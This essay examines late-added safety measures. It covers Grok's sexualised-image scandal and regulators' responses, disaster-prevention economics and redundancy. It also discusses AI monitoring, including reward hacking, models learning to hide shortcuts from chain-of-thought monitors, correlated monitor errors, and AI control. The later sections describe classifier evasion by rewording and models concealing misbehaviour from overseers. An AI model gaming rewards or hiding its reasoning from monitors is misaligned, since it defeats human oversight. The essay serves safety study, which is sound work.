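xAI's image and video generator, Grok Imagine, was at first a separate app. Winters (2026), in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, a letter from the Consumer Federation of America, writes that this app included some "friction for using real photos". Late in 2025 X put the editing tools inside the network itself. A user could then take a picture from a stranger's post, have Grok sexualise it and share the result on the same service, as Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, explains. The change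 removed an obstacle and supplied an audience.

xAI had been warned by then, both from outside and from within. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind such images, cites a 404 Media article from May 2025 about Grok undressing women in public on X. In August 2025 the Consumer Federation and 14 other groups asked for an investigation of Grok Imagine. X's own safety teams repeatedly told managers that the company's AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities, according to heise online's *Media report*, which summarises an investigation by The Washington Post.

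Some safeguards existed. X advertised "zero tolerance" of child sexual exploitation, and xAI's policies prohibited it. But Grok's published safety guidelines, which xAI had last updated two months earlier, required the model to assume that users meant well, according to *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*. Virginia's attorney general, who later sued, alleges that the image moderation was inconsistent and that Grok advised users which words to avoid.

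In November 2026 the company described classifiers that screen every request before Grok makes an image and check every image afterwards, but it did not say when it introduced them. Oregon alleges in its lawsuit that Grok lacked adequate filters at either stage. If the classifiers were already running in December 2025, they were far too lenient.

### Three million images, from a sample of 20,000

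According to the most widely quoted estimate, by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated these figures from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had generated (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

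The second figure, 23,000, is half a per cent of 4.6 million, so it must rest on about 100 images in the sample. Chance could have made that count 20 higher or lower, which gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes "at least 23,000", which treats an estimate as a minimum. Chance matters very little for the total of 3 million. The main uncertainty there is what counts as sexualised, and a reviewer cannot tell from a picture whether the person in it consented.

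A researcher who watched the Grok account for 24 hours estimated that it generated more than 6,000 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The campaign group's total averages about 11,400 an hour. Different definitions and dates could account for the gap. Even the lower rate comes to more than 140,000 images a day.

xAI and X sent the American CyberTipline 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation in December and 220,234 in January. This is weaker evidence, because the reports covered more than Grok's images and a company that searches harder will also report more.

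The people pictured could do little once the images had spread. Nearly 30 per cent of the sexualised images of children that the campaign group identified were still public at least a week later. In lawsuits, women and girls describe severe distress and humiliation, and continuing anxiety about who has seen the images.

### A paywall, then a block

On 2 January several news outlets were quoting an apology for an image of two young girls that Grok had posted on 28 December. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) points out that Grok had generated the apology at a user's request and that xAI itself had made no statement.

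Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect British users (Ofcom, 2026). That week X limited Grok's image features to paying subscribers. This probably reduced the number of people making such images, but it did not restrict what subscribers could ask for. Virginia alleges that the images continued and that the company began to profit from them.

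On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. DW reports that this applied to all users, including subscribers. X blocked requests to generate new images of this kind only where they were illegal. The next day, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the editing block was not yet working.

The block was also incomplete. In early February Reuters published a test in which nine of its reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves or colleagues, fully clothed. *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (Gairola, 2026) reports that Grok still produced sexualised images in private sessions, even after the reporters warned that the subject did not consent. In June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After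 xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit material still on the platform. Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results from Grok shortly before the state sued in November.

These tests show that the new safeguards could fail, but not how often they failed in ordinary use. A second random sample, taken after 14 January, would be the best way to measure how much the number of public images fell.

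People noticed the missing safeguard within days because the harm was frequent and Grok posted the images publicly. The Windscale Piles ran for seven years before the fire that tested their filters, and for most of that time a sceptic could reasonably say that nothing had happened, which nobody could say about Grok in January. But because the harm was so visible, the repairs may have focused on the public account, while private sessions, whose results outsiders could not see, remained easier to misuse.

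Delay increased the harm even though the problem was obvious. At the average rate the campaign group reported, each extra day added about 270,000 sexualised images, about 2,100 of which appeared to show children.

### The company's defence

In its statement of 23 November 2026, SpaceX called such material abhorrent and blamed users, who it said had broken its terms of service by "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company said it had acted promptly to tighten those safeguards, kept adjusting them as abusers changed tactics, and reported offenders to the police. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that xAI sued one user in July. By November the company was suing at least two.

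This is partly true. People who request sexual images of children are committing a serious crime, and some users worked hard to defeat the safeguards. In January, 404 Media reported on a Telegram channel whose members repeatedly jailbroke Grok.

But deliberate evasion is unlikely to explain most of the 3 million images. Grok was producing about 190 a minute, many in reply to requests that anyone on X could read. The change on 14 January also suggests that Grok's earlier safeguards had allowed users to put real people in bikinis, since otherwise X would not have needed a new block. The company's defence therefore fits the most extreme images better than the rest. Even if every user had acted in bad faith, X would still have needed a good filter to stop them.

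### Why the safeguards were thin

Lack of money is the least convincing explanation. xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had several dozen, according to heise online. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) that in December 2024, after the release of an earlier image model, he complained about the lack of safety resources. But xAI could have afforded a larger team. Employing 40 specialists at $500,000 each would cost $20 million a year, or about 17 cents for each of the 117 million people who were using Grok's AI features each month by March 2026. The small team more likely reflects managers' priorities than a lack of money.

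Kim's allegations are further evidence that xAI wanted speed. He alleges that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, called AI safety "useless", wanted to reach superintelligence before anyone else, and would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed poorly. He also says Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored him. These are one side's claims in a dispute over Kim's dismissal. Kim's specific warnings were about weapons and racial bias, and he left in September 2025, before the image editor moved into X.

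The Washington Post's sources put more of the responsibility on Musk. ForkLog reports that they described a campaign to make Grok more popular, in which Musk introduced a metric called "user activity seconds". The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that xAI asked staff who helped shape Grok's answers to sign a waiver agreeing to work with sexual material. The Independent writes that Musk told engineers to emphasize sexual features that would keep users hooked, and that Grok later rose to sixth place among free apps in Apple's US App Store. These articles draw on the same investigation, so they count as one source. Still, Kim and the Post's sources could both be right, if Musk wanted testing for some dangers and fewer limits on sexual content.

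A filter that annoyed users would have worked against that campaign, but it would have annoyed them differently from Anthropic's weapons classifiers, where nearly all the blocked requests may be harmless. Suppose a filter had caught 95 per cent of the 3 million sexualised images and wrongly blocked 2 per cent of the other 1.6 million. It would have stopped 2.85 million sexualised images and 32,000 others, so only about one block in 90 would have been wrong. Most of the frustrated users would therefore have been people who wanted sexualised images.

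xAI would have called some of those blocks mistakes too, because it wanted to allow sexual images of invented adults. On 14 January Musk posted that Grok's adult setting should permit roughly the nudity found in R-rated films, for imaginary adults but not real ones. This is the clearest sign of an objection to censorship, and it explains why xAI did not want to block all sexual content. It does not explain why Grok undressed real people, which Musk's own standard ruled out. A tool that starts from a photograph on someone's X account also has a strong clue that the person is real.

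The best-supported explanation is that xAI wanted more people to use Grok for longer and saw permissive sexual features as a way to achieve this. Haste probably made matters worse. Vergnolle suggests X's market value as another possible motive, citing a report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise it, though this is still only a suspicion.

Rival companies show that a stricter policy was commercially possible. According to heise online, the largest AI companies typically had strict rules on creating or editing such images, though a written rule is weaker evidence than a test of whether it works. In one lawsuit, a girl alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make thousands of abusive images of her, and the suit claims he chose Grok because it was less restrictive. The suit also accuses Stability AI of weakening its safeguards after users complained (SC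 Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026)). If that is true, xAI was not the only company to give in to users who disliked limits. A better filter on Grok would have pushed some abuse to other permissive tools, but it would still have kept those images from appearing automatically in front of X's large audience.

### Regulators and courts

Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, and its researchers then tested Grok on X using accounts Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator must issue a provisional finding and let X reply before it can decide. It had not yet issued that finding. The maximum fine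 is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports had mentioned Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that week. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule more than enforcement of its existing ones.

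In the United States, more than 30 attorneys general signed a joint letter to xAI, and California opened an investigation. The City of Baltimore (2026) sued in March under its consumer protection ordinance. Private plaintiffs have filed more than a dozen lawsuits over the images, and a federal judge refused to pause one of the largest or move it to Texas (Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. Both allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was unlawful in itself. No court has ruled on those claims.

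X made its two main changes long before any of these cases could reach a judgment. It introduced the paywall in the week that Ofcom first made contact, and the editing block two days after the formal investigation opened. X evidently responded faster to public anger and the threat of penalties than it had to warnings from its own staff. The timing doesn't prove that Ofcom forced the changes, since it was only one of many critics that month.

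## Whether late safety measures are undervalued, and what changes when the system learns

X tightened Grok's safeguards only after the images had spread. Governments often handle natural disasters similarly and spend far more on repairing damage than on preventing it. American elections provide some of the best evidence that people undervalue precautions.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in almost all of the 3,141 American counties. They compared changes in each county's vote with changes in its disaster spending and allowed for national swings, so a county that always voted Republican, or always flooded, could not produce the result by itself.

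Disaster relief won votes for the president's party. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points, and each extra vote cost an estimated $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending, such as money for flood defences and emergency planning, had no measurable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

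Preparedness was the better investment. When preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1 per cent higher, damage in the next cycle was 0.105 per cent lower. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the extra 1 per cent, or $6.7 million, saved about $49 million, roughly $7 for each dollar spent. Flood defences also last beyond one cycle, and after allowing for interest and wear, Healy and Malhotra put the full saving at about $15 for each dollar.

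Those figures have a wide margin of error. Each dollar could save anywhere from $1.60 to $13 in one cycle, though even the low end exceeds the cost. The $15 is also an average over projects the government chose to fund. If it chose the best ones first, the next dollar would save less than that average.

In the voting study, voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Voters may therefore have been responding to money they received, rather than preferring relief to preparedness. Even generous relief does not always help a politician. Herbert Hoover ran the relief effort after the Mississippi flood of 1927, and PoliSciData summarises research showing that his vote in the affected counties fell by more than 10 percentage points in the presidential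 election a year later.

### Popular but hard to see

Election results show what voters reward, which may differ from what they want. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20 per cent preferred relief. A second survey of 2,104 people in 2023, when Covid was less prominent, gave similar results.

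The researchers also described imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either disaster prevention or relief. Extra spending on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much additional support as extra spending on relief. To check that people meant what they said, Gilens and colleagues looked at real votes. Voters had approved 82 per cent of the disaster prevention referendums that state legislatures had put to them, compared with 75 per cent of all referendums from legislatures. Only 11 were on prevention, so nine passed when about eight would be normal. This shows that prevention is about as popular as other things on the ballot.

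Gilens and colleagues did not reanalyse the presidential elections, and both findings can be right, because their respondents knew what each governor had spent, while few real voters know who paid for a flood channel. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that state legislators typically think the public cares more about relief, which gives them little reason to publicise prevention.

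Another possible explanation is that voters distrust politicians. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) use a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational but cannot see politicians' motives. These voters re-elect the government even though they know it spends too little on prevention. For example, a voter who cannot tell whether a flood wall is useful or a favour to a building firm has little reason to reward the politicians who built it.

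There is good evidence that American governments underspend on preparing for natural disasters, and weaker evidence that ordinary people are to blame. Neither finding transfers easily to reactors or AI. Floods and storms are common enough for researchers to measure what a precaution saves, and 95 per cent of the county records included at least one event that did $50,000 of damage. Nobody can make the same calculation for an accident that has never happened. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which covers the risks of one of its AI models, describes its estimates of harm as "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data".

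The visibility of the precaution also matters. Voters overlook a flood channel because it is dull, whereas everyone near Windscale could see the filters, even though the danger itself was invisible.

### Why vindicated follies make good stories

People judge a decision differently once they know how it turned out, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1995 experiment, the legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters of those who judged in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Most of those who saw similar evidence but knew that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Anyone who now reads Leonard Owen's objection to the Windscale filters is in the second group's position.

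The choice of stories adds a separate distortion. Suppose that engineers mock 1,000 expensive precautions, half of them good value. Each good one has a 5 per cent chance of meeting the disaster it was built for, and each bad one, built for a less likely disaster, has a 0.5 per cent chance. About 25 of the good ones and two or three of the bad ones will prove useful. A writer who collects stories only of the precautions that proved useful would find that about nine in ten had been good value, although the true share among all 1,000 was half.

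A sceptic who counted only use would go wrong in the opposite direction, and write off 475 precautions that were worth buying.

Reporters don't write about defences like Fudai's on coasts where no tsunami has struck. To find out whether people undervalue precautions, researchers would have to start with decisions about them, including decisions that no disaster followed. Healy and Malhotra came close to this by including counties and years without disasters. The Windscale filters are a single case, remembered because of the fire. Writers on AI safety might be tempted to use them as a parable, though no published example has been found.

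### What you don't have can't leak

Some engineers object to late additions even when they work. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, argued in the late 1970s that designers were too quick to add protective equipment to plants that did not need to be so dangerous. In 1974 an explosion at Flixborough, Lincolnshire, had killed 28 people after a large stock of hot, pressurised cyclohexane escaped through a temporary pipe. Many engineers wanted better protection around such plants, but Kletz asked why the plant held so much of the liquid in the first place.

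His approach, called inherently safer design, is to keep less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a milder one, or use it at lower temperatures and pressures. For example, if a tank holds 40 tonnes and a barrier stops 90 per cent of any leak, four tonnes can still escape. A tank that holds one tonne can release no more than one, even with no barrier. The smaller tank also keeps its advantage when the maintenance budget falls, whereas added equipment has to work when a leak happens.

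The Bhopal disaster of 1984 became a standard example. The gas that killed thousands of people in the Indian city came from a chemical that the factory stored before turning it into pesticide. The tank's refrigeration and the flare meant to burn off escaping gas were out of use, and the scrubber could not handle the release. Storing much less of the chemical would have limited the disaster even with none of this equipment working.

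Kletz's advice is hard to follow late in a project. A company can choose a different process while designing a plant, but the owner of a finished plant may only be able to add a scrubber. Removing one danger can also create another, as air cooling did at Windscale. Smaller tanks, for example, may need more frequent deliveries by road. Kletz accepted that some hazards would always remain and need added protection, so his argument is a good reason to look at the design first but not to refuse a filter once the chimney is half built.

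### When another guard makes things worse

Scott Sagan's argument that safeguards can add dangers applies to people as well as equipment. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he points out that extra guards at a nuclear site may help stop a thief, but each one could also be a thief's accomplice.

With some invented figures, extra guards soon stop being useful. Suppose outsiders have a 1 per cent chance of attacking in a given year, each guard independently has a 50 per cent chance of stopping them, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being an accomplice who lets the material out. Each guard then adds 0.1 percentage points of risk from insiders. The first guard cuts the yearly risk from outsiders by 0.5 points, the second by 0.25 and the third by 0.125, so all three are worth having. The fourth cuts it by only about 0.06 points, which is less than the risk that guard adds, so the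 site becomes less safe.

Sagan describes two other ways redundancy can backfire. People may take less care because they expect someone else to catch a mistake, and an organisation that feels better protected may take larger risks. The survey of tsunami evacuation gives some support to the second, since people behind high walls were slower to leave.

AI developers could make the same trade. A classifier may allow a company to release a model that it would otherwise have kept back. If the classifier halves the danger from a model, but the company then releases one that is three times as dangerous, the danger rises by half. Whether the classifier has made anyone safer depends on what the company would have done without it, which outsiders can rarely know.

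Layers are still useful, though these arguments imply a limit to what adding them can achieve. In the guard example, three guards are much better than none. Sagan's dangers are also easier to avoid when the layers differ in kind. Adding a locked door, for example, avoids the risk that another guard will help a thief from inside or relax because others are on duty. Passenger aircraft rely heavily on duplicated systems and are very safe. It is sensible to ask what each new layer might break and who might rely on it too much, which the designers of the Fermi 1 plates apparently failed to do.

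### Smoke does not try again

Kletz and Sagan were writing about plants and organisations. AI adds a different difficulty, because the danger can change in response to the safeguard.

Smoke does not change in response to what a filter catches, but a person whose request a classifier blocks can reword it. If each new wording has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker needs 14 attempts for a better than even chance of success. The attacker can then reuse or publish the successful wording. A classifier that stops 95 per cent of a fixed set of attacks may therefore stop far fewer than 95 per cent of determined attackers.

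In the cost test, r, the share of harm a layer prevents, is therefore no longer a fixed property of the equipment. It depends on how many attempts attackers get and how fast the developer responds. A company that runs its own model can close suspicious accounts and retrain the classifier, as Anthropic did after the bypass of Fable 5, whereas the Windscale engineers could not improve their filter during the fire. Adaptation can therefore favour the defender too. It favours the attacker most when a single success is enough, as it would be for someone who needs one working recipe.

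### A model that stopped mentioning its shortcuts

A model can learn to get past a filter during training without anyone intending it, whereas attackers know that they are trying to get past one.

During reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a score for each attempt. Training then makes the behavior that scored well more likely. Sometimes the easiest way to get a high score is a shortcut, such as changing a program's test instead of fixing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a shortcut often shows up there in plain words.

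A second model can read another model's chain of thought and raise an alarm. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that this could catch far more reward hacking than watching only the model's actions and answers. Even a weaker model could do the monitoring, as GPT-4o did when it checked o3-mini.

An obvious next step is to take points off whenever the monitor detects a shortcut. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 30 per cent of the time and earns one point, while a shortcut succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The monitor takes off 0.8 points whenever the reasoning mentions the shortcut. On average, an honest attempt earns 0.3 points, a shortcut that the reasoning mentions earns 0.1, and an unmentioned shortcut earns 0.9. Training will favour the unmentioned shortcut, even if the system has no plan to deceive. If a separate check of the finished work caught 80 per cent of all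 shortcuts and took off the same 0.8 points, an unmentioned shortcut would earn 0.26 on average, and honest work would score best.

OpenAI's researchers found that a light penalty on the models' reasoning improved their behaviour. With enough pressure, however, the models learned to hide their intent, as Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. His title refers to training a model on the same signal people use to check whether it is misbehaving.

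Google did this by accident in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released, according to a passage from the company's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The passage gives three results, which measure different things.

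| Change during training | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Down 61 per cent | How often words related to reward hacking appeared |
| Up from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent | The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them |
| Up 26 per cent | Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts |

The 61 per cent is the fall in how often the words appeared, not in the number of shortcuts that the model discussed openly. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, using the 26 per cent as a rough guide, 126 at the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. The words became rare much faster than the admissions did, perhaps because the model mentioned each shortcut more briefly in its reasoning, or because it discussed fewer shortcuts that it did not go on to take.

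Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought it was improving quickly, but judging by its solutions, shortcuts were becoming more common. Even a perfect reader of the reasoning could have caught at most 89 per cent of shortcuts at the start and 64 per cent at the end.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The exact figures come from one small run, though, and could be very different in a large model.

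Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. They also report that Gemini 4 Argon, the model Google did release, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

Some pressure to evade the monitor remains even when it is kept out of the scoring. Suppose 10 of every 100 models a company might train would be deceptive, and a monitor catches nine of those. If the company discards the models it catches, one of the remaining 91 is still deceptive. That is a much smaller share than 10 in 100, and discarding models creates much less pressure than a penalty on every answer during training. But if the company keeps adjusting its training until the warnings stop, it may again be teaching the model to evade the monitor.

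Written reasoning could also become less informative without any such penalty. OpenAI found that its models increasingly reasoned about how someone might be grading or watching them, a habit it calls metagaming, and warned that this reasoning may not stay visible. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist.

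A model's tendency to cheat can also change. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the report is right, the models themselves have improved, and any monitor would have less to catch. The report would be stronger evidence if it relied on checks of the finished work rather than searches of the models' reasoning for admissions of cheating.

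### Does the checker make the same mistakes?

A monitor adds little protection if it misses the same things as the model it watches. This is a concern because developers train their models on much the same public text, and a company may build its monitor from an earlier version of the model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If they picked wrong answers at random, they would match about a third of the time on questions with four choices. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that models used as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

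Choosing the same wrong answer in an exam is different from missing a dangerous act. A checker also has an easier job than the model it checks, since it can often spot an altered test without being able to write the program. GPT-4o successfully checked o3-mini, which shows that a checker can be less capable than the model it checks, even when both come from the same company.

The most worrying kind of shared mistake is one where the model's reasoning persuades the checker. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Bronson Schoen of the safety group Apollo Research, covers research on models whose training rewards had drifted from their stated values. As the gap grew, the models produced more reasoning that justified what they were going to do anyway and fooled monitors more often. Schoen therefore considers messy, jargon-filled reasoning more reassuring than it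 looks.

A developer can reduce the overlap by using checks that work in different ways. Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier, for example, made more independent errors than a pair of classifiers. A check that runs the finished program is unaffected by the model's explanation. The useful measurement is how often the checker misses the model's own mistakes. If it misses 5 per cent of the examples that researchers wrote but 40 per cent of the model's own mistakes, it will let through eight times as many of those mistakes as its test score suggests.

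### More layers or a different machine

AI developers have mostly chosen several layers of safety measures. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers safety training, safeguards that act while the model is answering, monitoring of accounts after release, and a programme that gives trusted users special access. It also has a section on AI control, the use of restrictions and monitoring to prevent harm even if the model cannot be trusted. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large international group of experts with the backing of about 30 governments, also recommends this layered approach, known as defence in depth.

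The best argument for late safety measures is that nobody yet knows how to prove that a trained model is safe. Engineers can inspect a reactor's design, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training, and tests cover only a few of the situations the model will meet. Google's 2025 safety plan, which Mowshowitz reviews in *On Google's Safety Plan*, therefore combines training meant to give the model the right goals with monitoring and access limits that should still help if the training fails.

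Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, takes a similar view of AI inside nuclear plants. Its guidance encourages designers to assume an AI component will fail and to make sure the plant stays safe when it does. Designers then don't have to estimate how often the component will fail, which may be impossible for a trained model. For example, if an AI system recommends a pump speed, a simple device that doesn't use AI can block any speed outside a safe range.

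The rule is harder to apply to a general assistant. An engineer can write down a pump's range of safe speeds, but there is no comparable list of safe answers or safe computer programs. Developers can still apply the rule to what an AI agent is able to do. For example, an agent without the password to a bank account cannot empty the account, however persuasive the agent is. This kind of layer doesn't depend on the model's honesty or another model's judgement, but it also stops the agent from doing useful work with the account.

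The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to change what developers build. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI". One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

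Building an AI without goals of its own is close to Kletz's advice. Bengio considers an AI's pursuit of its own goals its most dangerous feature, and a system without goals would have no reason to hide its reasoning or disable a monitor. If this approach worked, it would remove the reason a capable agent adapts to the safety layers around it, which is what makes those layers unreliable.

One objection is that a system that only answers questions would be less useful to companies, which want agents that can do a job from start to finish. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what a capable agent would do next and carrying out the answer. Nobody has yet shown that developers can train such a system to match the leading models, or that goals would not emerge in it anyway.

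Bengio's proposal partly answers the first objection by using the Scientist AI as a guard. The guard would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. The threshold would have to be very strict. If an agent took 10,000 actions a day, each with an independent one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster that day would be about 63 per cent.

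Used this way, the Scientist AI would itself be an added layer. It could be a better checker than another agent because it would be less likely to share the goals of the agent being checked, though it might still share mistaken beliefs learned from the same data. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so he evidently sees no contradiction between recommending layers for current systems and working on a different design.

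For models already in use, added layers are the only practical choice, and evidence from classifiers shows that they can stop a great deal of misuse. But a more capable model may find more ways around them, so a layer that is good enough today could become inadequate without changing. A safer design might avoid that problem. It could fail, and it would take years to develop, which is a reason to fund the research now, while the layers still work.
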